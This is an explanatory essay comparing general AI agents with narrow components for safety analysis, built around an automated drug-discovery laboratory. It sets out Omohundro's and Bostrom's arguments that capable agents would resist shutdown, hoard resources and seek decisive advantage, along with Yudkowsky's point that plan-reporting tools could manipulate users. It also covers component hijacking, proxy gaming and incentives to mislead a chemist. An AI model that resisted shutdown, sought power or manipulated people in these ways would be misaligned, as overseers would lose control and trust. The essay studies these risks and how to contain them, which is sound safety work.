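# Narrow AI components and general agents: how the choice changes safety analysis

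## What are a narrow component and a general agent?

Engineers can build a broadly capable AI system as a general agent, a single system that chooses its own actions across many domains in pursuit of a goal. They can also build it by joining components, each of which does one stated task with defined inputs, outputs and limits. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI are based on a general agent. Most engineering, from aircraft to telephone networks, has used components, and Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) applies this approach to AI by modeling general intelligence as a growing collection of task-bounded services. The choice changes what an analyst has to examine in safety analysis, the work of finding out how a system could cause harm. The analyst of an agent examines its goal and what it might do to reach it. If the system is made of components, the analyst checks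 whether each one keeps to its task and what happens when they run together.

### One laboratory, built twice

Consider an automated laboratory that looks for new drugs. Laboratories roughly like this already exist and are called "self-driving laboratories". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle as representing the current state of knowledge, selecting the next experiment, translating it into a protocol that machines can execute, and executing it. A system called Eve established this pattern for drug discovery.

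In the single-agent build, a large language model (a program that learns from text to predict and produce language) runs the whole cycle. The operators connect it to other models, to the robots and to the internet, and tell it to find a drug for a particular disease. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a controller interprets the goal, splits it into actions, calls tools, observes the results and revises the plan. ChemCrow coordinates chemistry tools in this way to do jobs such as calculating properties and planning syntheses, and Coscientist extends the pattern to laboratory equipment. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) mentions recent prototypes in which language models plan and run experiments end to end on robot arms and other instruments. Li and colleagues rank these systems on four levels, from lowest to highest: fixed workflows, agents that adapt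 their computations, agents that respond to physical experiments, and agents that set a scientific agenda. An agent told only to "find a drug" must choose its own approach, so it would rank at or near the highest level.

The component build uses five programs. A fixed script passes each program's output to the next, and a chemist approves each molecule before the robots make it.

| Component | Input | Output | Objective | Limits |
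|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property predictor | A molecular structure | Estimates of potency, toxicity and solubility, with error ranges | Smallest error on molecules with known measurements | Returns numbers only; flags structures unlike its training data |
| Molecule generator | Desired property values; the list of reactants in stock | Candidate structures | Best predicted properties | Proposes only what the stocked reactants and the laboratory's equipment can make |
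| Synthesis planner | One target molecule | Ranked routes from available chemicals to the target | Likely reactions, few steps, obtainable reagents | Cannot order chemicals or start a reaction |
| Robot scheduler | Approved routes; the list of free instruments | A timetable | Earliest finish for the approved jobs | Cannot add jobs or alter a route |
| Reactor temperature controller | A thermometer reading; a set temperature | Heater power | Smallest gap between reading and setting during the run | Fixed power ceiling; cuts the heat if the reading fails or passes a maximum |

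The details are invented, but the parts have real counterparts. Li and colleagues observe that most specialised models in chemistry are still fixed mappings, such as from molecule to property. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* explains that planners such as ASKCOS and AiZynthFinder break a target molecule down into feasible precursors and weigh the likelihood of each reaction, the number of steps and the availability of reagents. The limit on the generator is based on *Generative Models as an Emerging Paradigm in the Chemical Sciences*, which suggests asking for the best molecule that a given robotic platform can make, since the platform will have a fixed stock of reactants and a fixed range of conditions.

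A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes close to the whole arrangement. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes how its central control module directs a liquid handler, a robotic arm, a plate reader and a high-temperature reactor. According to the Jensen Lab's *toward autonomous molecular discovery*, ASKCOS proposes the synthesis routes, and rule-based algorithms make up for some of its shortfalls. The platform designs molecules, makes them, measures them and repeats the cycle with the new data. A laboratory can therefore automate the whole cycle without one general agent directing it, so automation alone does not distinguish a general agent from a system of narrow components.

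The two builds differ in who makes certain decisions. Li and colleagues point out that with conventional chemistry models, the user still decides which evidence to trust, how to repair a failure and when to stop. The component build leaves those decisions to the chemist and the script, while the single-agent build gives them to the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that language-model agents reduce the amount of special-purpose software a laboratory needs but require higher reliability, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard, while a false sentence would only mislead.

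### Four properties that the word "general" runs together

"Narrow" and "general" can refer to several different properties of a system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality, and grades each on its own scale. Comparing agents with components requires a slightly different set of properties: range of tasks, range of knowledge, goal scope and freedom to act. A real system can have a high degree of any one of these and little of the other three.

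**Range of tasks** is the number of different tasks a system does for its users. An office suite such as Microsoft 365, leaving aside its AI assistant, handles documents, mail, spreadsheets and meetings. But it uses very little knowledge of the world, has no goal, and does little until a user clicks something.

**Range of knowledge** is how much information about the world the system's outputs depend on. A next-token predictor, the most basic form of language model, takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Predicting well across the whole web requires knowledge of grammar, chemistry, law and gossip. Yet the predictor does one job, and its computation ends when it has returned the probabilities. A translation function is similar. Translating a German chemistry patent well into English requires some knowledge of chemistry, but the function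 outputs only text.

**Goal scope** is how much of the world, and how much of the future, a goal depends on. William Nordhaus's DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that maximises human welfare over centuries, with later years discounted. Its objective covers the whole planet, but the model is a short set of equations for answering one type of question, and its output is a table of numbers for economists to discuss.

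**Freedom to act** is how much a system does without anyone approving each step. A chess program picks every move itself, but it can affect only the board. A self-driving car has the same freedom on a public road, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and excludes them from its scope.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy and efficacy separately because of the difference between the chess program and the car. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5 on a grid, by how much a system can change its environment and by whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through human intermediaries, or physical. The chess program would score 1. The laboratory's temperature controller has only a single dial, but it would score 3 because it heats a real vessel. A far more versatile system that can act only through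 people would also score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as a rough guide, but a narrow task can have serious physical effects regardless of the exact scores.

Goal scope differs from goal complexity, which is how many subgoals and steps a goal requires. Winning at chess takes intricate planning, but its scope is narrow because it depends only on what happens on the board. "Keep the world's forests from shrinking" is a short instruction with an enormous scope. Scope is probably more useful than complexity for analyzing how a system might affect the rest of the world.

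The single-agent laboratory scores high on all four properties, so it is easy to mistake them for a single property. A component is narrow in its task and its goal, but it may have some freedom to act, as the temperature controller does, and very wide knowledge. An engineer could build the synthesis planner on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that agents built on the same foundation model can have hugely different profiles, depending on the tools and the environment that engineers give them, so the same model could be used in either laboratory.

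### Two definitions of generality

Published definitions differ on this point. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, find that the common practice of counting a system's use cases gives unstable results. If a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, the use case could be social media, translation or next-token prediction. Choosing social media makes the model look general, but by the same reasoning a basic encryption routine is even more general. Choosing next-token prediction makes the model look narrow. They instead define a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and the list of functions it offers to other software gives a rough count. They concede that this definition is not fully rigorous, but it allows a system to be very large internally and still specialised,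 much as a company with accountants, recruiters and a sales force may sell a single service.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence by around a hundred experts, classifies AI systems by their underlying model. It counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. The model remains general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks, and any system built on it also counts as general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, and gives chess as an example of the latter.

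A translation service that runs on a language model but only translates text is general-purpose AI to Bengio and colleagues, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised. They also differ on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose because models of its type can be adapted to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call a server that accepts molecular sequences and returns structures specialised, because it offers its users one service.

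A tester can use the number of possible requests to estimate how much behaviour there is to cover, and the Report's label is a useful warning that a system with a narrow interface may still have abilities for other tasks. But neither definition measures the scope of a system's goal or its freedom to act. If the single-agent laboratory had one text box, for the name of a disease, users could request only one task, so the laboratory would count as narrow by that measure alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly address this, since they also want a specialised system's services to be well specified, and "find a drug" is not. The Report's definition errs in the other direction, because a property predictor adapted from a model like AlphaFold 3 would count as general-purpose AI even if it only ever returned three numbers.

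### The vocabulary of goals

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes as the goal ranks them. In the standard theory, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of action *a* = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P is a probability and U is the utility function. Few working AI systems contain an explicit U, but much of the theory of AI risk starts from this idealisation.

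Suppose U for the single agent is 1 if a working drug ever reaches patients and 0 otherwise. Getting a working drug to patients is then the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Reactor time, money and staying switched on are not part of U, but they make that outcome more likely, so they become instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The claim that capable agents would seek power for this reason is central to many arguments about AI risk.

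The temperature controller's goal fits on one line. Let *s* be the set temperature and *x*ₜ the thermometer reading at second *t* of a run that lasts *T* seconds:

score = −[(*x*₁ − *s*)² + (*x*₂ − *s*)² + … + (*x*_T − *s*)²]

Each reading is an observable, a quantity that a sensor, test or log can measure directly. *T* is the horizon, the stretch of future time over which results count towards the goal. Events after second *T* don't affect the score, and events outside the vessel affect it only if they change the reading. The drug goal, as written, has no horizon, so a drug in thirty years counts as much as a drug next spring. The controller's goal is more precise, but the reading is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want, which in this case is a successful reaction. If the thermometer slips out of the liquid, the controller can get a perfect score while the batch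 is ruined.

In the table, "objective" has two meanings. The temperature controller adjusts the heater to meet its objective while it runs. The property predictor, when in use, only computes its estimates and stops. Its objective was used earlier, during training, when developers adjusted its internal settings until the errors became small.

An objective only ranks outcomes, whereas a specification states what a system must do, under which conditions, and what it must never do. The controller's specification might be to hold the reading within one degree of any setting between 20 and 150 °C for the length of the run, and never to apply heat without a valid reading. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare the difference between a specification and the running code to the difference between a job as managers prescribe it and the work people actually do, which sociologists have repeatedly found goes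 beyond the prescription. Writing a specification therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished system meets it. For "find a drug", even the conditions are hard to write down.

Anyone choosing between the two laboratories has to know whether the limits in the table would hold. They need to know whether engineers can test or prove those limits, even for a planner that contains the whole chemical literature, whether training for one task produces a system that does only that task, and whether five components that each keep to their limits stay harmless once a script connects them. A controller whose score ends with the run may have no reason to seek extra money or to stay switched on, or its designers may have replaced that worry with one about whether its thermometer readings can be trusted. The component laboratory also has to find drugs about as well as the agent does, because otherwise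 competing firms will have a strong reason to build the agent. Even a molecule generator that never exceeds its limits could design a poison for a chemist who asks for one.

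## Why do many AI risk arguments assume a single agent?

The worry that a drug-finding agent might hoard money or resist being switched off comes from an argument that took shape between 2008 and 2014. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, disputed the natural assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess robot. Unless its designers took great care, he predicted, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reworked the idea into two theses, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The whole argument has four premises:

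1. Expected utility: a sufficiently capable system chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, and its utility depends on the state of the world.
2. Orthogonality: almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not want anything that people would approve of.
3. Instrumental convergence: for most final goals, survival, resources and self-improvement all raise the chance of success, so a capable system will probably pursue them.
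4. Decisive advantage: one such system could get so far ahead that no person, institution or rival system could stop it.

If all four premises hold, and the system's goal differs from what people want, people lose control of their future. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives a similar summary of the argument made by the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, before criticizing it. The premises describe one system with one goal, and a component could fail to fit any of them.

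### Expected utility and what the theorem proves

Omohundro expects capable systems to maximise expected utility because systems that do anything else can lose resources for nothing. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in New York, the traveller drives to Memphis, then Chicago, then back to New York. Each leg looks like an improvement, but the trip burns fuel and ends where it began. Anyone who noticed the pattern could repeatedly charge a fee for each leg. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher utility than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis.

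The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, makes the link between consistent preferences and expected utility exact. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
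- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. The continuity condition lets us find the values of U. We can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, which for the laboratory agent might be a working drug and a wrecked reactor. If the agent is indifferent between an inconclusive experiment and a gamble with a 30% chance of the drug and a 70% chance of the wreck, then the inconclusive experiment has a utility of 0.3.

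U therefore summarises preferences that the agent already has. The theorem holds whatever those preferences are about, and whether or not the agent stores U or calculates with it. An agent that cared only about the next thermometer reading could meet every condition. Karnofsky remarks that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, or to any other set of actions, without the program trying to maximise any single quantity.

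*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives three cases in which the conditions barely constrain an agent. A null agent never acts, so it has no choices that could conflict. An indifferent agent values all outcomes equally, so anything it does maximises its utility. An agent that acts only once cannot contradict an earlier choice, and its action always fits a utility function that assigns 1 to what it chose and 0 to everything else. Drexler thinks the same is true of fixed predictive models. A translator turns one string of text into another, and it cannot violate the conditions however much knowledge and reasoning it uses.

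Besides the theorem, the first premise therefore requires a system that makes many connected choices and whose utility depends on the wider world. The property predictor and the synthesis planner in the component laboratory each return an output and stop. The temperature controller makes one choice after another, but its score depends only on thermometer readings up to the end of the run.

Drexler's cases show that the theorem alone doesn't imply a power-seeking agent. They don't establish that components are safe, since a harmful program could satisfy the theorem's conditions just as trivially. They also have little bearing on an agent that works for months towards an open-ended goal, which is the system Omohundro had in mind.

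Omohundro also expects consistency because a self-improving system would search its own design for every weakness that someone might exploit, and remove those that were easy to remove. Competitors in a market and rival species in evolution, by contrast, punish only the inconsistencies they have found. Bostrom is less sure, at least about beliefs. A bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that refuses to bet, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, loses little by staying incoherent and saves some effort. The same is probably true for preferences, and certainly true for a component that receives only the inputs its script passes on and cannot rewrite itself.

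### Goals and the reasons to seek power

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. This makes orthogonality easier to accept, because such skill is useful for any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His thesis doesn't require moral scepticism, because a system could be an excellent planner without being fully rational, even if every fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but it needn't make him worse at planning.

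The component approach is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and Drexler even uses the thesis to support it. If almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then a highly intelligent system can have a goal limited to one task and a short time. Components weaken the alarming use of the thesis, in which nobody knows what the system's goal will be, because their designers choose a small goal and write it down. However, a caveat from Bostrom applies to these designers too: orthogonality is about which combinations are possible, and it may still be hard to give a system the goal one has in mind.

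Instrumental convergence covers five subgoals in Bostrom's version: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and more resources. Keeping the same goals makes the list because an agent whose goals change tomorrow will stop working towards the goals it has today. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with a condition, that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the single-agent laboratory has a 40% chance of getting a drug to patients if it keeps running, and a 10% chance if someone switches it off and others take over. Its utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so avoiding the shutdown is worth 0.3. For the temperature controller, a shutdown after the run has ended is worth exactly 0, because nothing that happens then affects its score. (A shutdown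 during the run is a different matter, and whether narrow goals really remove the reasons to seek power needs a longer argument.)

A component may also lack the relevant actions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined. Breaking into another computer isn't a chess move, so the program cannot consider it. More computing power would let it look further ahead in the game, but only at chess positions. This is true of a chess program, but Omohundro was describing a chess robot, and he defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to achieve its goal. His premise doesn't apply to a component as long as its search space stays the one its engineers defined. This gets harder to guarantee as the permitted outputs get richer, because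 a program that can write and run arbitrary code, for example, has a very large space to search.

### Could one system outrun all checks?

Bostrom treats decisive advantage as a special case. An agent would value its own improvement most if its goals were fairly unbounded and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future as it liked. He calls an agent with no serious rivals a singleton. He says that when an agent may have rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. The single-agent assumption therefore depends on one system improving itself and gaining a lead fast enough.

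In Drexler's model, components don't improve themselves. Developers improve a translation system, for example, and other AI services can do part of that work. He thinks engineered systems, unlike organisms, don't need to modify themselves. In his view, the rational-agent model began as an idealised picture of human decision-makers, so it includes assumptions that suit living things, such as continuous existence and learning from one's own experience.

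Omohundro doubts that such restrictions would hold. He argues that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve, and that if it cannot alter its own code, it may build another program to do the work. But a system will try to get around a barrier only if it has a reason to. His reply depends on the first and third premises, so it is a strong argument against relying on restrictions for a general agent, but a weak one for a component that never had such a reason.

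Drexler reports that people discussing AI safety informally have widely assumed that AI components would together amount to one powerful agent. He thinks this is a mistake, because a set of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function. Suppose two schedulers share a laboratory's instruments, and each can book spare time as insurance. If neither does, each scores 3. If both do, each scores 2. If only one does, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each scheduler does better by booking spare time whatever the other does, so both book it and score 2. A single agent in charge of both timetables would never choose 2 each when 3 each was available, provided its utility function rises with both scores.

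Drexler regards some of this disunity as useful. An operator can have one service propose a plan and a rival service criticise it, or can consult one without telling the other, and neither is possible with a single agent. His argument shows that rational components need not act as one agent, though some sets of them still might. He accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent, or that one could emerge unintentionally.

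### The "tool AI" dispute

Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute had taken for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. In his account, a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports that action and its likely results, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Since nearly all software separates calculation from execution, Karnofsky expected that programmers could leave out the execution even in a very general system. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not addressed the point clearly in writing.

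Some components, such as the synthesis planner, are tools in Karnofsky's sense. The temperature controller is not, because it acts without human approval. A system that drew up plans on every subject but only reported them would be a tool without being narrow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later that year that "just report the plan" hides most of the difficulty. To explain a plan so that the user ends up with accurate beliefs, a program has to model the user and choose its words by their effect, which makes the words actions. He took up a reader's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program answers that death is certain and near. If the patient despairs and dies, the forecast is correct and the disease is gone at no cost. Users also can't check many plans. No one can read a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a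 cancer-curing protein and tell how the protein will fold.

Yudkowsky also denied that software mostly gives advice. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the drawbacks of asking a human would outweigh the benefit of the human's judgement.

Using narrow components solves part of this problem. The synthesis planner's objective doesn't depend on how the chemist responds, so the planner has no incentive to produce a persuasive falsehood. Drexler argues more generally that a system that optimises for results has an incentive to manipulate its client's decisions, while one that optimises for the results the client would get *by following* each option does not. He adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. The protein example is weaker than it was in 2012, because a separate structure predictor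 can now check some such claims. Yudkowsky's remark about the burden of asking holds up better. Karnofsky had already heard the objection that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and he answered that this called for security measures against reckless programmers. That may be right as policy, but it means giving up the prediction that advanced AI will mostly be tools.

### A worst case, a forecast and the systems that exist

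One can defend the single-agent model without believing that such an agent is likely, just as an engineer can design a sea wall for a once-in-a-thousand-years storm without predicting one. Bostrom's conclusions fit this reading because he presents them as warnings about what designers "cannot blithely assume", for example that a system built to calculate the digits of pi would leave people alone. Omohundro's claims are harder to read this way because he predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same architecture.

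Preparing for a hostile superintelligence as the worst case may not cover dangers of a different kind, just as a sea wall built for the worst storm doesn't protect against an earthquake. If components can fail through the way they interact, those preparations may not address such failures.

The single-agent model might still describe present systems. The first premise requires preferences that steer a long series of actions in the world. A language model can rank outcomes when asked, but even perfectly consistent rankings would fall well short of this, because a system could produce them without ever acting on them.

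Drexler has since argued, in an essay on "open agencies", that language models themselves are not goal-seeking agents. They generate varied outputs in response to prompts, and users discard most of these. He grants that they can imitate characters that behave like agents, some of which have threatened people they took for enemies. For this reason he suspects that an agent built out of a single language model is a poor starting point for safe AI. He would have some models propose plans, others criticise the plans, and others carry out single steps with budgets and deadlines. He does not object to using a single agent for narrow tasks such as driving.

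The assumption of a single agent has shaped practical safety work as well as theory. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that most current methods were developed with one powerful system in mind. Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and constitutional AI, which has a model criticise its own answers against written principles. Others are process supervision, which rewards good intermediate steps as well as good results, and monitoring a model's written reasoning. These methods make sense if the first system with human-level general ability is one agent from one developer, who can test and correct it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think such ability may instead appear first in a network of weaker agents. In the component laboratory, a developer could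 apply all of these methods to the language model inside the synthesis planner without learning what happens when the planner's routes reach the scheduler.

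## How would broad capability be built from separate components?

A team could build the component laboratory in six steps: choose a task, restrict what the component receives and can use, train it and test it against a specification, freeze the result, connect it to the other components, and eventually let some components develop new ones. In principle this method can produce any capability that a computer can have because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, the Church–Turing thesis implies that simple fixed operations can be combined to carry out any computation. But the thesis implies only that some combination exists, and it might have billions of parts that nobody understands. Engineers need parts that are small enough to check but still large enough to be useful.

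### From a task to a frozen component

Analysts of AI risk usually start with a system and ask how it will behave. In his 2019 report on CAIS, Drexler instead starts with a behaviour, which he calls a service, and asks what could provide it. The team building the synthesis planner therefore begins by writing down the service: given one target molecule, return ranked routes to it from available chemicals. The team can provide this service with rules, a search algorithm or a neural network, and can later swap one for another.

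Next the team restricts the planner's inputs and resources. Drexler accepts that the inside of a trained network may stay unreadable, so he puts the controls at its boundary. If the planner never receives the laboratory's staff list, in training or in use, it can't reveal the list. It might still infer some information it wasn't given. For example, a planner trained on patents might guess which companies are working on which disease. But some information can't be inferred, and Drexler gives the example that nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics data that contains no language. The restriction also limits what the rest of the system can learn from the planner, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, even in a code that people can't read. Developers can also cap the model's size and computing time, and decide what it keeps from one run to the next.

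This works well for a planner that has seen only chemical reactions, but much less well for one built on a foundation model, whose training data covered most of the public web. Such a planner lacks very little information, so the team has to rely on restricting what it can do.

The team then trains the planner on known reactions and tests it against its specification. Drexler expects stronger optimisation for a bounded task to constrain a component more tightly. A planner that spends computation on anything other than routes will be slower or less accurate, so training that rewards speed and accuracy will select against it. This argument holds only if off-task activity reduces speed or accuracy, and an unused ability inherited from the foundation model may have almost no effect on either. Testing should still be easier than it would be for an agent, because a component without wider goals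 is less likely to behave well only when it is being watched. How much a test or a proof can establish depends heavily on the component.

After the tests, the team freezes the planner so that the version in use is the one that passed. The laboratory can still log failed routes, and the developers use the logs to train a new version, which has to pass the tests again. Drexler mentions self-driving cars, whose developers can pool millions of miles of driving a day, far more than one car could learn from. The training objective still influences the planner after it is frozen. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that a frozen system receives no more rewards but still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. An analyst can therefore use the training objective to predict what the frozen component will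 do.

### Connecting the parts

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take three old software engineering principles for connecting components, including modularity and separation of concerns, and apply them to AI. Modularity means dividing a system into parts with agreed interfaces, so that a team can develop and test each part independently. Separation of concerns means that each part deals with one aspect of the problem, and engineers can change it without knowing the others. If the laboratory buys a new reactor, for instance, someone may have to rewrite the temperature controller, but the planner can stay as it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, as an example of a good module. Because it does only this, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and nearly all complex software now relies on it.

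The third principle, least privilege, gives each part only the access that its task requires. An AI model in use typically needs its input and some computing hardware. It doesn't need the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. The laboratory's engineers might assign privileges like this:

| Component | Access it needs | Access it should never have | Harm it could still do if someone hijacked it |
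|---|---|---|---|
| Property predictor | One structure at a time | Internet, files, robots | Rate a toxic molecule as safe |
| Molecule generator | Desired values; read-only stock list | Power to change the stock list | Propose a dangerous molecule |
| Synthesis planner | One target; a reaction database | Supplier accounts, the reactor | Propose a route that explodes |
| Robot scheduler | Approved routes; read-only instrument list | The chemist's approval record | Waste time, or let a material spoil |
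| Temperature controller | A set temperature, one thermometer, one heater | Internet, other instruments | Heat to the fixed power ceiling |

Every row has an entry in the last column, including the one for the property predictor. It has access to almost nothing, but it could hurt someone because other parts of the laboratory act on its numbers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model whose text is sent directly as email replies. An attacker can use such a model to spread a spam worm. An attacker can also trick one module into using privileges that another lacks. Each part therefore has to check what it receives. For example, the laboratory's script could check each route before the chemist sees it and reject any that uses a reagent on a hazard list. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also recommend keeping several different implementations of a module, mainly so that the system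 keeps running when one fails. With two planners, the chemist could also compare their routes.

Everitt and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, represent CAIS as a causal influence diagram. This is a graph showing what each decision-maker controls, what information it has and what it is trying to achieve. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities and solid arrows for causes, while a dotted arrow into a square marks information available for that decision. In their CAIS diagram each service has its own decision and its own utility, drawn in its own colour, and the output of one service can be the input to another. Three of the laboratory's components would look roughly like this in the same notation, with square brackets for decisions and angle brackets for utilities:

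```
desired
values ··> [generator:  ··> [planner:  ··> [scheduler:
            molecule]        route]         timetable]
               |                |               |
               v                v               v
           <predicted        <route          <finish
           properties>       quality>         time>
```

A diagram of the single-agent laboratory would show all its decisions in one colour, all serving one utility. In the component version, no arrow runs from the timetable back to the generator's utility, so the generator gains nothing by influencing the scheduler. If a developer retrains the generator to propose molecules that the laboratory ends up making successfully, its score will depend on the chemist's approval. It then has an incentive to propose molecules that look good to a tired chemist. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that predicts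 share prices. If enough people trust its forecast that a company will collapse, the forecast may cause the collapse and be scored as accurate.

An engineer who wants to keep components separate therefore has to track where feedback goes as well as data. The diagram helps with this, but only for one component at a time. Everitt and colleagues concede that although CAIS can be seen as a collection of agents, the overall system doesn't fit naturally into an agent-centred view.

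### Improvement without a self-improving system

A laboratory can be built from five components, but general intelligence would require a huge number of them, including many that nobody has thought of yet. Drexler calls his services "comprehensive" because they include the service of developing new services. He argues that if AI gradually automates human tasks in general, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI will gradually automate AI research. Better tools speed up the research that produces further tools. By 2017 developers were already using automated search to find better training settings, learning algorithms and network designs, although people still had to define what to search through.

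Suppose the laboratory needs a new component to predict how long a molecule will last in storage. One service interprets the chemist's request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, train candidates and test them. Another monitors the finished predictor in use. Building a better training service would be a separate development project with its own tests. As in today's research community, improvement comes from the whole process of research and development, not from a single program or person improving itself.

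Drexler gives practical reasons for separating development from use. A translation program doesn't need to include the machinery for building translation programs. Development can also use far more data and computing power than running the product does, and developers can test a product that doesn't change at length before anyone relies on it.

He also argues that developers would gain little by building the skill of AI development into an agent that modifies itself. In the classic story, a system improves itself until it is capable enough to take over. Such a system would have to be very good at developing AI before it became dangerous in other ways, so its developers could first use that skill to build ordinary services while inspecting the steps in between.

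Drexler thinks people will probably build such an agent unless something actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. But he shows that rapid improvement doesn't require one.

The components that develop other components are also the hardest to keep narrow. A storage predictor returns one number, while a development service returns software, which could do almost anything. A flaw in the service could end up in everything it builds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise a related worry that automation makes very fine specialisation possible, and a tool fitted too closely to one situation may fail in any other. They call this "hypertelia", a term from biology for organs that have grown too large for their function, such as a deer's overly heavy antlers. A person or a higher-level algorithm has to decide what each component should specialise in.

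### Splitting up a large task

Drexler tests his approach on engineering design because it looks like a bad case for him. A useful design system would have to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, and these are the abilities that worry people about a superintelligent agent. He divides the work into levels. If a chemist asked for a new reactor vessel, it would go roughly as follows:

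1. A conversational interface turns the chemist's words and sketches into an informal description: a vessel that survives hot acid and fits on the bench.
2. A second level turns this into a formal specification, with temperatures, concentrations, dimensions and a working life, and goes back to the chemist where it has to.
3. A core loop generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
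4. A shared library stores useful designs, so that later projects can build on them.
5. Designs that pass screening and beat their competitors go into use, and the results help developers improve the design system.

Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. An all-purpose agent that could design vessels would also have to do each of these jobs, so Drexler argues that it would be no simpler and would only hide the jobs from view. When the work is divided among components, none of them has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about some state of the world. Human oversight also adds less work than one might expect, because designing the vessel already involves finding out what the chemist wants. He doesn't claim that this is enough to avoid every bad outcome, because people can get exactly what they think they want and be worse off.

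Drexler makes a similar argument about medicine. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money. Different systems can do these jobs, and none of these systems needs a definition of human welfare. The law already requires people to oversee clinical treatment and experiments on living subjects.

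In 2019 Drexler also found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research, or anything as broad, as a single task for a generic system to learn. His doubt looks less justified now that researchers have built prototypes similar to the single-agent laboratory. His claim that developers don't need to take this approach still stands.

### Who proposes, who criticises and who decides

Large language models came with broad abilities, so developers could no longer assume that a component would know only what its task required. Drexler's essay on open agencies therefore describes roles without specifying which systems fill them.

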